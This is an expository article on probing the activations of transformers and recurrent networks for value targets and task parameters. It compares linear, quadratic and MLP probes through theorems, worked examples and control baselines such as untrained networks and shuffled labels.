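# Probing sequence models for task values and task parameters, and whether linear probes suffice

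## What probes, value targets and task parameters are

A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from the internal numbers of a larger neural network, whose weights stay fixed. If the probe predicts well on data kept out of its training, those internal numbers carry information about the quantity. Much of the early work looked for grammar, such as parts of speech, in networks that process text. Later work has looked for value targets and task parameters. A value target is a number for how good something is, such as a move or position in a game, or for how likely a question is to be answered correctly. Task parameters are the hidden quantities that define the task behind a sequence. For either kind of target, researchers can use a linear probe, which can only compute a weighted sum of the internal numbers, or a nonlinear probe, which can do more of the calculation itself.

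### Sequence models and their activations

A sequence model takes a list of items, called tokens, and predicts the next one. In a language model the tokens are words or pieces of words; in a model of a board game they may be moves. The dominant design is the transformer. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), h₀, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention brings in a weighted mix of information from the vectors of other tokens, which in a next-token predictor means earlier tokens only. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write layer ℓ as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

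h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attn(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLP(h′ₗ)

This running sum is the residual stream. Its content for one token after a given layer is a vector called that token's activation, or hidden state, and most probes take this vector as input. *Transformers Learn Transition Dynamics when Trained to Predict Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses transformers trained on games of Connect Four, with 8 layers and 512 numbers per activation. The language model Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per activation.

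### Linear and nonlinear probes

The practice of fitting a linear probe to every layer goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image classifiers. At each layer, Alain and Bengio trained a separate classifier, softmax(Wh + b), where h is the activation, W is a table of weights, b is a set of constants, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. They blocked the probes' training signal from flowing back into the network, so training the probes did not change it. In ResNet-50, an image network, the probes' error on validation images fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block.

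When the target is a number and not a class, the softmax drops out and the linear probe is simply

ŷ = Wh + b.

A two-layer nonlinear probe puts a hidden layer in between:

ŷ = W₁ ReLU(W₂h),

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Chen and colleagues used this form, and a linear probe without the constant b, to predict seven numbers from 512. Their linear probe has 3,584 weights and their nonlinear one, with 512 hidden units, has 265,728. That extra capacity is what the debate over the right class of probe is about.

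To train either kind, researchers run the frozen network on many inputs, store each activation with the true value of the target, and adjust the probe's weights to reduce its error. Alain and Bengio point out that this is a convex problem for a linear probe with the usual error measures, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. A nonlinear probe has no such guarantee, so a bad score may result from its training.

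Training a probe requires splitting the data into a training set for fitting the weights, a validation set for deciding when to stop, and a test set for the reported score. Chen and colleagues sampled 679,000 positions for each probe, one from each game, and split them 8:1:1. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), a study of a transformer trained on Othello, used a separate probe for each layer, with 512 games for validation and another 1,000 for testing.

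Five scores recur in this literature.

| Score | Definition | Score without any information | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error (MSE) | Average of (prediction − target)² | The target's variance, from always guessing its mean | 0 |
| R² | 1 − MSE ÷ variance of the target | 0 | 1 |
| Accuracy | Share of cases put in the right class | Share of the commonest class | 1 |
| AUC (area under the ROC curve) | Chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one | 0.5 | 1 |
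| Pearson correlation (r) | Covariance of prediction and target ÷ product of their standard deviations | About 0 | 1 |

R², Pearson's r and mean squared error (MSE) can disagree. On held-out data, R² is negative when a probe does worse than predicting the mean. Pearson's r ignores scale and offset, so predictions exactly ten times too large still have a perfect r but a high MSE. Pearson's r also makes a probe look better than R² does, since an r of 0.58 means that the best straight-line fit accounts for only about a third of the variance (0.58² ≈ 0.34).

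Chen and colleagues give an example of a different conflict. The true values of seven moves are (0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.3, 0, 0.5, 0.4). The prediction (0.7, 0.8, 0.2, 0.35, 0, 0.5, 0.4) is close to every true value but ranks the wrong move highest. The prediction (0.8, 0.6, 0.05, 0.4, 0, 0.1, 0.2) ranks the right move highest, but its MSE is nearly five times as large. Which prediction is better depends on whether the researcher cares about the values or the choice of move.

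### Values and temporal-difference errors

"How good" has an exact meaning in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a rule for rewards. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. In Connect Four, the state is the board, an action is a choice of column, and the reward comes at the end and depends on the result. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

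The return is the sum of future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The state value V(s) is the expected return for an agent that starts in state s and follows a given policy. The action value Q(s,a), or Q-value, is the expected return for an agent that takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

Suppose an agent in state A can stop, which gives a reward of 7 and ends the game, or go on, which gives no reward and leads to state B. In B, going left gives 4 and going right gives 10, and either ends the game. Let the discount γ be 0.9. If the policy always takes the best action, then V(B) = 10, Q(A, go on) = 0.9 × 10 = 9, Q(A, stop) = 7, and V(A) = 9. If the policy instead tosses a fair coin in B, V(B) drops to 7 and Q(A, go on) to 6.3, which makes stopping the better choice. Value targets therefore depend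 on the policy, and probes trained on different players' Q-values have different targets. They also depend on the discount. With γ = 0, the values are "myopic" and count only the next reward, so Q(A, go on) = 0.

Agents usually have to learn such values from experience, and the temporal-difference (TD) error is the signal many of them learn from. Sutton and Barto, in their textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*, illustrate it with a commuter who leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip. Reaching the car takes 5 minutes, it is raining, and the commuter now expects another 35. The first estimate was 10 minutes too low, and the commuter can correct it at once without waiting to get home. For Q-values, when the agent always goes on to choose the best action, the error is

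δ = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a),

where r is the reward just received, s′ the new state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. If the agent in the example has the right values for B but still estimates Q(A, go on) at 5, then going on produces δ = 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4. With a step size of 0.5, the agent raises its estimate by half of that, to 7. The error depends on the next state and reward, so nothing can calculate it until they arrive. A probe for the TD error therefore has to read a later token than a probe for the Q-value it corrects.

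These quantities appear in language models as well as in game players. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 70B small decision tasks as text and measured the correlation (r) between features of its activations and Q-values, myopic values and TD errors. A value target can also be defined without an MDP's equations, for example as the share of simulated games that a search program wins after a move, or the fraction of attempts in which a language model answers a given question correctly.

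### In-context learning and task parameters

Llama was not trained on those particular decision tasks. Anything it learned about them came from its prompt, with its weights unchanged, which is called in-context learning. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) describes the basic case as a prompt of input–output pairs, x₁, y₁, …, x_N, y_N, followed by a new input. An unknown function produced each y from its x, and the model has to predict that function's output for the new input. The function can differ between prompts, so the model cannot simply store the answer in its weights.

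The best-studied case is linear regression. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), each x is a list of 20 random numbers, and each y is the weighted sum w·x. The task parameter is w, a list of 20 random weights that is new in every prompt and never appears in it. Other task parameters include the rules in force in a game and the type of opponent that produced the moves.

A task parameter normally stays the same through a whole sequence, while a value changes with every move. The evidence about the parameter grows as the sequence continues. Twenty noiseless examples are generally enough to determine w, but after five examples infinitely many weight vectors fit equally well. A probe reading an early token can recover w only as well as the evidence so far allows, and the researcher has to decide whether its target is the true w or the best estimate a learner could have made by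 then. Chen and colleagues use the term differently, calling their move values "parameters" of the decision process, although these change with the position and are value targets in the sense defined above.

### A target that a linear probe cannot read

To see how the two kinds of probe differ, suppose an activation has two coordinates, a and b, and the data consist of four points.

| a | b | 2a + 3b | ab | Best linear prediction of ab | Nonlinear prediction of ab |
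|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A linear probe with weights 2 and 3 computes the weighted sum 2a + 3b exactly, but no linear probe can explain any of the variation in the product ab. For a probe with weights u and v and constant c, the mean squared error over the four points is 1 + u² + v² + c², because the cross terms cancel. This is smallest when u = v = c = 0, where the probe always predicts the mean, 0, so its error equals the target's variance, 1, and R² is 0.

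A nonlinear probe with four hidden units gets every point right:

ab = ½ [ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a)].

This formula gives the product at the four points but not in general. At a = 2, b = 3, it gives 2 instead of 6. A nonlinear probe can likewise fit its training data with a rule that fails on other data, which is one reason to score it on held-out data that cover the full range of cases the claim is about.

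Now suppose a later layer adds a third coordinate equal to ab. A linear probe can read the product perfectly from that layer, with a weight of 1 on the new coordinate and 0 on the others. The layer has put the product in a form that a weighted sum can pick up, without adding information, since a and b already determined the product.

### Four questions about a probe's score

People tend to run together several questions when they say that a network "represents" something.

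Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats whether an activation contains information about a target as a question about their mutual information, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Any probe that reliably beats an uninformed guess on held-out data is evidence that the information is present. Failure is weaker evidence of absence, because the probe may be too simple, as the linear probe was for ab.

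*Is it linearly readable?* This question is about the form in which a network represents information. Alain and Bengio's linear probes of an image classifier improved with depth, even though, as they stress, later layers cannot contain more information about the label than earlier ones. The same limit applies to a transformer layer's activations across all tokens, but not to a single token's activation, because attention can bring in information from elsewhere in the sequence. If a probe that reads one token scores better at a later layer, the improvement may therefore reflect new information, an easier form, or both. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset.

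A probe, even a linear one, can recover a quantity that the network never computed. For example, a linear probe will read 2a + 3b from any network that carries a and b as far as the probed layer, whether or not the network ever computes that sum. This happens easily in the residual stream, because whatever enters it stays there until a later layer cancels it. Probing the raw inputs and an untrained copy of the network as control baselines helps to distinguish quantities the network computed from those the probe assembled itself.

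A probe's score cannot show whether the network uses the quantity being probed, because the probe's prediction and the network's output are computed separately from the same activation. Barez and colleagues note that an activation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later part of the network uses. Belinkov describes a test by Ravichander and colleagues, who built training data in which a linguistic property took the same value in every example, so that it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations of models trained on this data. To find out whether a network relies on a quantity, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes as well.

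## Arguments for linear probes and for nonlinear ones

Researchers who prefer linear probes want a good score to reflect how a network already represents a quantity. Those who prefer nonlinear probes want to measure how much information about the quantity an activation contains, in any form. Both groups cite mathematical results, and much of the dispute is about how broadly those results apply.

### Capacity and the network's own linear reads

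A common argument for linear probes is that they can compute little themselves. In Connect Four, the moves so far determine the position, and the position determines the value of every move under best play. A large enough nonlinear probe, with enough training data, could therefore learn to evaluate positions from any activations that preserve the list of moves. Its high score would be evidence more about the probe than about the network. A linear probe cannot do this calculation, but it can still memorise its training data. With fewer training examples than coordinates, it can generally fit any labels, so it needs held-out data as much as any other probe.

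The other common argument for linear probes is that a transformer's own components also read the residual stream linearly. Apart from a rescaling step, each component first multiplies the activation h by a matrix. An attention head does this to compute a query and a key, which together determine how much weight one token gives another, and a value, which is the content passed between them. An MLP block multiplies h by its first weight matrix before applying a nonlinearity. At the end, the unembedding matrix turns h into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. If the network represents a quantity along one direction, any of these components can read it with a single weight vector, just as a linear probe can.

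However, a component can work with quantities other than the sums it takes as input. The earlier four-unit formula for the product ab has the form of an MLP block, so such a block can compute ab from an input from which a linear probe cannot decode it. Linear input maps make it convenient, but not necessary, for a network to hold quantities in linear form.

### The architectural argument

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that linear representation is necessary, at least for a large class of features. They assume that layers add their outputs to the residual stream, that all token positions share the same weights, and that the unembedding matrix and the path by which attention copies content from one token to another are both linear maps. Standard transformers meet these assumptions, apart from the rescaling of activations.

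They then define a "communicable" feature f. It must take the same value in at least two contexts, and a linear map W in the network must expose it. This means that some weight vector φ satisfies

φ·Wh(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c,

where h(c) is the activation in context c and g turns the feature's value into a number. The proof has four steps.

1. Combine φ and W into one vector, w = Wᵀφ, so that the output is w·h(c).
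2. Take two contexts with the same feature value. Their outputs are equal, so w·(h(c₁) − h(c₂)) = 0, and the two activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w.
3. Split each activation into a part that produces the output and a remainder perpendicular to w.
4. Since w depends on the feature and the network's weights but not on the context, the parts that carry the feature lie in the same subspace in every context.

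The steps are sound, but the definition already contains most of the conclusion. A feature is communicable if a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates gives its value in every context, so a perfect linear probe for it exists by definition. The theorem shows that communicable features lie in a fixed subspace, but it does not show that the features a network uses are communicable. For example, ab is not communicable at the input to the MLP block above. Saurez and colleagues note an exception in attention, where the weight between two tokens depends on the product of a query and a key, and features that work through this product may not have the invariance. MLP blocks are a second exception, and they contain a large share of a transformer's weights.

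In their main experiment, they trained a two-layer transformer to divide whole numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of its linear output map. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy on validation data, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20% (guessing gives about 1%). The linear probe succeeded only in the runs where the network arranged the numbers in a circle. This supports the claim that a linear output map pushes the last layer towards linear form, because without that map the network used a linear form only in some runs. But an ordinary transformer has an MLP at every layer that takes the residual stream as input, so the result also gives a reason to expect some nonlinear forms in the middle of the network.

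Their other experiments are better evidence that linear representations are common in practice. In Llama 3 8B, they used the activation for a class name, such as "France", as a direction for classifying descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower", without any training. The best attention head classified 83% of descriptions correctly among five countries and 84% among six groups of animals, but only 52% among six emotions. Choosing the best head inflates these numbers somewhat.

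Architecture may not be the main reason that representations are linear. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves that, in an idealised limit, two common types of nonlinearity cannot strengthen linear structure in their input and generally weaken it. If this holds more widely, the learned weights have to produce the linear structure and keep restoring it.

### The information-theoretic case for richer probes

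Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. On their view, probing estimates the mutual information between a target T and an activation R, and a weak probe gives a worse estimate. The mutual information is

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R),

where the entropy H(T) is the uncertainty about the target beforehand and H(T|R) is the uncertainty left once the activation is known. Nobody can calculate H(T|R) directly. A probe that assigns probability q(t|r) to each answer provides an upper bound on it, namely the probe's cross-entropy H_q(T|R), which is the average of −log q(t|r) over held-out cases. It follows that

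I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R).

The two sides differ by the average divergence between the probe's probabilities and the true ones, which can't be negative. A better probe therefore always gives a tighter bound, however complex it is.

A similar result holds for numerical targets such as move values. Write m(R) for the true average of T given the activation. For a probe f,

MSE of f = average variance of T given R + average of (f(R) − m(R))².

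The first term is the same for every probe, so only the second depends on the choice of f. If a nonlinear probe comes close to m(R), the performance gap between it and a linear probe measures how far the best weighted sum falls short of the best possible prediction. If the nonlinear probe trains badly, the gap understates this shortfall.

Pimentel and colleagues applied their method to BERT, a language model that reads whole sentences. They trained deep MLP probes to predict each word's part of speech and kept the best of 50 for each estimate. In English, the uncertainty about the part of speech was 3.61 bits. A probe of BERT's activations reduced it to 0.23 bits, and a probe of fastText vectors, which ignore context, reduced it to 0.39, so BERT's activations added only 0.16 bits. In Basque, the estimated addition was −0.06 bits. The true figure cannot be negative, because BERT's activation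 also identifies the word. Even strong probes can therefore miss enough information to reverse a comparison between representations.

Pimentel and colleagues also prove that if no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about any property of the sentence as the sentence itself. This counts against their own approach, because a perfect probe would then teach researchers about language and nothing about BERT. The same holds for a game, since the list of moves already contains everything needed to work out the values. Layers differ instead in how easily a later component could extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues recommend studying this "ease of extraction", but they offer no measure of it and doubt that a probe's number of layers is a good one. Comparing a linear probe with a nonlinear one is a crude attempt to measure it.

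### Features that no single direction captures

Lee and colleagues distinguish two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The strong version holds that networks represent all the features they use as directions, while the weak version holds that they represent some features this way. Counterexamples can refute only the strong version. In the best-known counterexample, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. They tested the models with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", which could be answered by moving around a circle.

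How accurately a linear probe can decode a feature that lies on a circle depends on the probe's target. Suppose day k, from 1 to 7, sits at the point (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7). A linear probe that predicts k as a single number can reach an R² of only about 0.66, because days 7 and 1 are neighbours on the circle but six apart as numbers. A linear probe that predicts the two coordinates is exact. A linear classifier with one output per day is also perfect, since it can give each day a weight vector pointing at that day's position. The weekday circle therefore refutes the idea that every feature is one direction, but a linear probe with several outputs can still decode the day.

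Later work casts doubt on whether positions between the days on the circle mean anything. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) fitted a smooth ring through the seven days in layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B and moved an activation around it at constant speed. The model's predictions changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days. These in-between positions do not seem to encode the time of day, since 99.8% of the variation between clock hours lay outside the plane of the circle. Activations from natural text also formed seven clusters. For this model, a seven-way classifier fits the evidence better than a probe for a continuous angle. GPT-2 also has a circle but may not use it, since its accuracy on the weekday questions is trivial.

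Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) describe a harder case for linear probes in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent networks, which keep one running vector instead of a separate vector for each token, to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. The smallest networks used the same directions to store the symbols at every position, but a different scale for each position.

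A one-coordinate example shows why a weighted sum fails here. Let two symbols x₁ and x₂ each be +1 or −1, and let the network store h = x₁ + 0.1x₂. The sign of h gives x₁. But x₂ is +1 when h is 1.1 or −0.9, and −1 when h is 0.9 or −1.1, so no threshold on h separates its two values, and the best linear prediction of x₂ has an R² of about 0.01. A nonlinear probe can find x₁ from the sign of h, subtract it and multiply the remainder by 10, which gives x₂ exactly.

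Csordás and colleagues tested this explanation by altering the stored vector to replace one symbol with another and checking whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. The table gives the success rate under three assumptions: that each symbol had its own linear subspace, that each pair of neighbouring symbols did, and that each position had its own scale.

| Size of the network's vector | Subspace per symbol | Subspace per pair | Scale per position |
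|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The larger networks had room for a separate subspace for each position and used it. This suggests that the nonlinear code is a response to lack of space, so large transformers may have less need of it. But even a network with thousands of coordinates can run short of space if it has to track many more quantities than it has coordinates. Frequency in the training data may also matter. Lee and colleagues cite a study of two language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, that found linear representations of relations whose terms often occur together, such as country and capital, but not of rarer pairings, such as company and chief executive.

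### The affine-invariance theorem and quadratic probes

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, derive the choice of probe from a symmetry of the network. Suppose two language models give the same logits on every input x. Let γ(x) and γ*(x) be their final activations, with d numbers each, and Λ and Λ* their output matrices. Then

Λ*γ*(x) = Λγ(x).

If the columns of Λ* are linearly independent, Λ* has a left inverse, so γ*(x) = Bγ(x) for a fixed matrix B. B is invertible if Λ also has rank d and the activations span all d dimensions. If the output layer has a bias for each token, the final activations of the two models may also differ by a shift, so they are related by an affine map, h ↦ Bh + b.

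The outputs give no reason to prefer either model's coordinates, so Lee and Kondor require a family of probes to be stable, meaning that if some probe in the family computes a score from h, another must compute the same score from Bh + b. They also require the family to be shallow, which means it consists of all weighted sums of a finite list of continuous functions. They prove that the only such families, apart from the one containing just zero, are the polynomials up to a fixed degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes with a constant term, and degree 2 adds squares and products of pairs of coordinates.

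In one dimension, for example, shifting x² by 1 gives x² + 2x + 1, which is still a polynomial of degree 2. Shifting ReLU(x) moves its kink, and since the kink can move anywhere, the shifted versions can't all be written as weighted sums of a fixed, finite list of functions.

The theorem is a good reason to try degree 2 after degree 1, but it does not show that MLP probes depend on arbitrary coordinates. The family of MLP probes with 512 hidden units, each with its own bias, is also stable under affine changes of coordinates, because the first layer's weights and biases can absorb them. This family fails only the second requirement, since the sum of two such probes can need 1,024 hidden units. So the uniqueness result holds only for the theorem's definition of "shallow".

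Full quadratic probes are also large. For the 512-number activations in the Connect Four model described earlier, one output needs 131,841 coefficients, and for Llama 3 70B it needs about 33.6 million. Lee and Kondor therefore use a rank-1 form,

ŷ = (v₁·h + b₁)(v₂·h + b₂) + w·h + c,

which has 1,539 adjustable numbers for 512 coordinates and is still stable under affine maps. With v₁ reading a and v₂ reading b, it computes ab exactly for all values of a and b, which the ReLU formula does not.

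Lee and Kondor's main test on language models uses subject-verb agreement. If +1 stands for singular and −1 for plural, the product of the subject's and verb's values is +1 when they agree. Lee and Kondor trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties on single tokens from three Pythia models. They then applied these probes to a subject and a verb and fitted second-stage probes to the resulting 60 scores. The table gives each probe's AUC.

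| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank-1 quadratic | Rank-1 gain over linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 16.8 points |
| Pythia 160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 19.0 points |
| Pythia 410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 20.0 points |

The rank-1 probe beat the full quadratic, even though the full quadratic can represent everything the rank-1 probe can. The full quadratic scored at least 0.995 on its training data, so it was overfitting. The inputs also mattered, since linear and product probes fitted to the raw activations did 20 to 32 points worse than the rank-1 probe on the 60 scores.

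These gains show how much a product term can help a probe when the target is defined as a product, but they are weaker evidence about how Pythia represents agreement. Lee and Kondor paired subjects with verbs from different sentences to stop the probes from exploiting features of particular sentences. Pythia therefore never processed the two words of a pair together and cannot have computed whether they agreed. It represented each word's grammatical number in a form that linear probes could read, and the second-stage probe did the multiplication.

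The symmetry holds for the last layer, where a linear map produces the output, and part of it extends to earlier layers. If one ignores the rescaling, one can apply any invertible linear map to the whole residual stream and keep the output unchanged by adjusting the matrices that read from and write to the stream. Probes for middle layers should therefore be stable under such maps too. But two models with identical outputs can differ in other ways in the middle. One might hold b directly, while the other holds a and b + a³ and subtracts a³ in a later MLP block. No affine map recovers b from a and b + a³, so a linear probe could read b exactly in the first model but not in the second. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers may have weaker, richer or only approximate symmetries, which could justify other families of probes.

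This limits the theorem's practical use, because many probing results come from middle layers. Lee and colleagues make the same criticism of two earlier theoretical defences of linear representation, which also cover only the last layer. They note that linear probes and steering for sentiment work best in the middle of the network.

### Unrestricted maps and the replies

Researchers who believe that representations are nonlinear have reason to use more powerful tools to find them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can go badly wrong, even with a method that alters activations instead of only reading them. The method, causal abstraction, tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. A researcher learns a reversible "alignment map" φ that turns an activation into new coordinates, and assigns some of them to a variable of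 the algorithm. The researcher then runs the network on two inputs, copies those coordinates from one run into the other, applies the inverse of φ, and lets the network finish. The test counts as a success if the output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any reversible function, a perfect map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it. They assume that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs always produce different activations, that some activation at each layer can produce each output, and that the network has enough neurons in a suitable order. Roughly, this works because each activation then identifies its input. The map can therefore pair each activation with whatever the algorithm would have computed for that input, and can supply an altered activation that leads to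 the required output.

Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that training can find nonlinear maps that match a network to an algorithm it does not carry out. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. Pythia 410M began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer nonlinear map gave nearly perfect results at every stage, even before the model had been trained. Linear maps succeeded only as the model learned the task. An untrained network does not carry out this algorithm, so the nonlinear map must have supplied it. Sutter and colleagues explicitly compare this to nonlinear probing, where the probe may likewise compute the answer itself.

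One reply is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively attractive because linear maps tracked the model's learning closely, but say they can't justify it formally. A follow-up, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), shows that linear maps can also mislead. In its hypothetical example, a language model has an extra neuron g that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine (−1) or feminine (+1) and affects nothing. Another direction, n, determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can mix the two into u = (g + n)/√2 and v = (g − n)/√2. Copying u from a second sentence with the same n, while keeping v, changes n by half the difference between the two values of g. If n is −0.5 (singular) in both sentences, replacing a masculine subject's u with a feminine subject's moves n to 0.5 and makes the verb plural. Gender then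 seems to control the verb, although nothing in the original network connects them. The researchers found such cases in pretrained models, in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) argues that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions does not establish where the network represents each variable.

Another reply is to judge a map by how well it works on new kinds of cases. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that loose rules about maps would allow too many claims about representation, and argue that generalisation and prediction are the best guide to which maps to admit. Sutter and colleagues' own results give this some support. Their nonlinear maps worked on ordinary held-out sentences but failed on sentences with names that had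 not appeared in training. Random splits of the data would not have revealed this. The equivalent test for a nonlinear probe of move values would use openings absent from all the training games, and the test for a probe of regression weights would use weights outside the training range.

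## Reading a probe's score: baselines and changes across layers

Even when a probe works on new kinds of cases, its score may reflect something other than what the network has learned. An R² of 0.6 for move values could be strong evidence of learning or no evidence at all, depending on how well the same kind of probe would do without the trained network. Researchers test this by replacing one part of the setup at a time and retraining the probe.

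| Control baseline | What changes | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | The prediction is always the mean or the commonest class | The targets are easy to guess |
| Noise inputs | Random vectors replace the activations | The training or scoring procedure is faulty |
| Raw inputs | The text, moves or board replace the activations | The probe can do the whole job from the input |
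| Untrained network | Random weights replace the trained ones | The architecture passes on enough of the input by itself |
| Control task | Random labels, fixed for each word, replace the real ones | The probe memorises words |

### Guesses, noise and shuffled labels

A baseline that predicts a single constant is often too easy to beat. In a game, average values may drift during play, so a probe that reads only the move number can beat the overall mean. A fairer baseline predicts the average for each move number. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a similar baseline for small sequence models trained on three synthetic tasks. Guessing from sequence position alone gave accuracies of 0.500, 0.242 and 0.177 on these tasks. Probes trained on labels shuffled between sequences averaged within 0.003 of these figures at every layer, while the real probes scored between 0.938 and 1.000.

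In their Connect Four work, Chen and colleagues also give the probe noise as input, which tests the probing procedure itself. Random vectors carry no information about the target, so a held-out score clearly above that of a constant guess suggests a mistake, such as tuning the probe on the test set.

Shuffling the labels is a stricter check because it keeps the real activations and the correlations among their coordinates. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes probes with 8,192 inputs but only 100 examples, few enough to memorise. The researchers shuffled the labels 200 times per layer and reran the whole procedure each time to see how high the score could get by chance.

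### Raw inputs and untrained networks

When a network's input is a list of game moves, a probe on its activations may score well only because the activations still contain those moves. Training the same kind of probe on the raw input shows how much of the score this explains.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a value target, whether a model's answer to a school maths problem is correct. Six simple measures of the text's length and the model's confidence predicted this with an AUC of 0.731, and the hidden states alone reached 0.745. The two together reached 0.797, so the hidden states added 0.066 to the baseline, much less than their own score suggests. On logic puzzles, the result depended on what the baseline included. Once it included the difficulty of the proof and the length of the prompt, the gain from hidden states was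 0.106 on all 680 questions, but only 0.032 on the 599 fresh ones, with a confidence interval that included zero.

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed 16 language models for properties of words, such as the last letter. Their baseline was the best of several predictors that saw only simple facts about the word, such as its length and which letters it contains. When the prompt did not ask about the last letter, the activation at the end of the prompt still seemed to carry some of this information if the probe was compared with always guessing the most common answer, but not if it was compared with the stronger baseline.

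The untrained network is a baseline for what the architecture does without learning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead fish. In the paper's experiment, a simple probe predicted reviewers' sentiment with some success from a BERT model's representations of 300 film-review sentences, even though the model's weights were entirely random. A random layer scrambles its input but doesn't necessarily erase it, so a probe can learn to recognise the trace of a word such as "terrible".

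The choice of which weights to randomise affects what the baseline comparison measures. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) kept the trained word vectors of ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent networks, and randomised everything above them. Their comparison isolates what training added to the use of context. Using a fully random network would have combined that with what training added to the word vectors.

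### Random features and reverse predictivity

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a linear probe can score highly on a random network if the network is wide enough. In the paper's simulation, two hidden numbers z, each between −1 and 1, pass through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then through a small ReLU network. A linear probe is trained to recover z from the network's output. When the network's weights were random, the probe's R² was already close to 1 at a width of about 100. A wide random network computes many different nonlinear functions of its input, and a weighted sum of these can approximate almost any smooth target.

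More complex targets need more random functions. Two smooth coordinates need relatively few, but the value of a Connect Four position may need far more, because it can change completely when one piece is in a different place. An untrained copy of the actual network is therefore a better guide than the theorem.

To separate a trained network from a random one, Kutluozen and colleagues also run the prediction backwards. Reverse predictivity measures how well the target z predicts the activation f:

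R²_rev = 1 − (average of ‖f − Wz − μ‖²) ÷ (total variance of f),

where W and μ are the best-fitting weights and constants. Suppose an activation has 100 uncorrelated coordinates, each with variance 1, and two of them hold z exactly while the other 98 have nothing to do with it. A linear probe recovers z perfectly, so the ordinary, forward R² is 1. But z accounts for only 2 of the 100 units of variance, so the reverse R² is 0.02.

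In the simulation, reverse R² was about 0.2 for wide random networks. At a width of 1,024, it was 0.78 for networks trained to report z, and 0.99 when that training included weight decay, which penalises large weights. Forward R² was 1.00 in all three cases. Weight decay probably raises reverse R² because reading z from a direction with little variance requires large weights, so the penalty favours networks in which z accounts for more of the variance.

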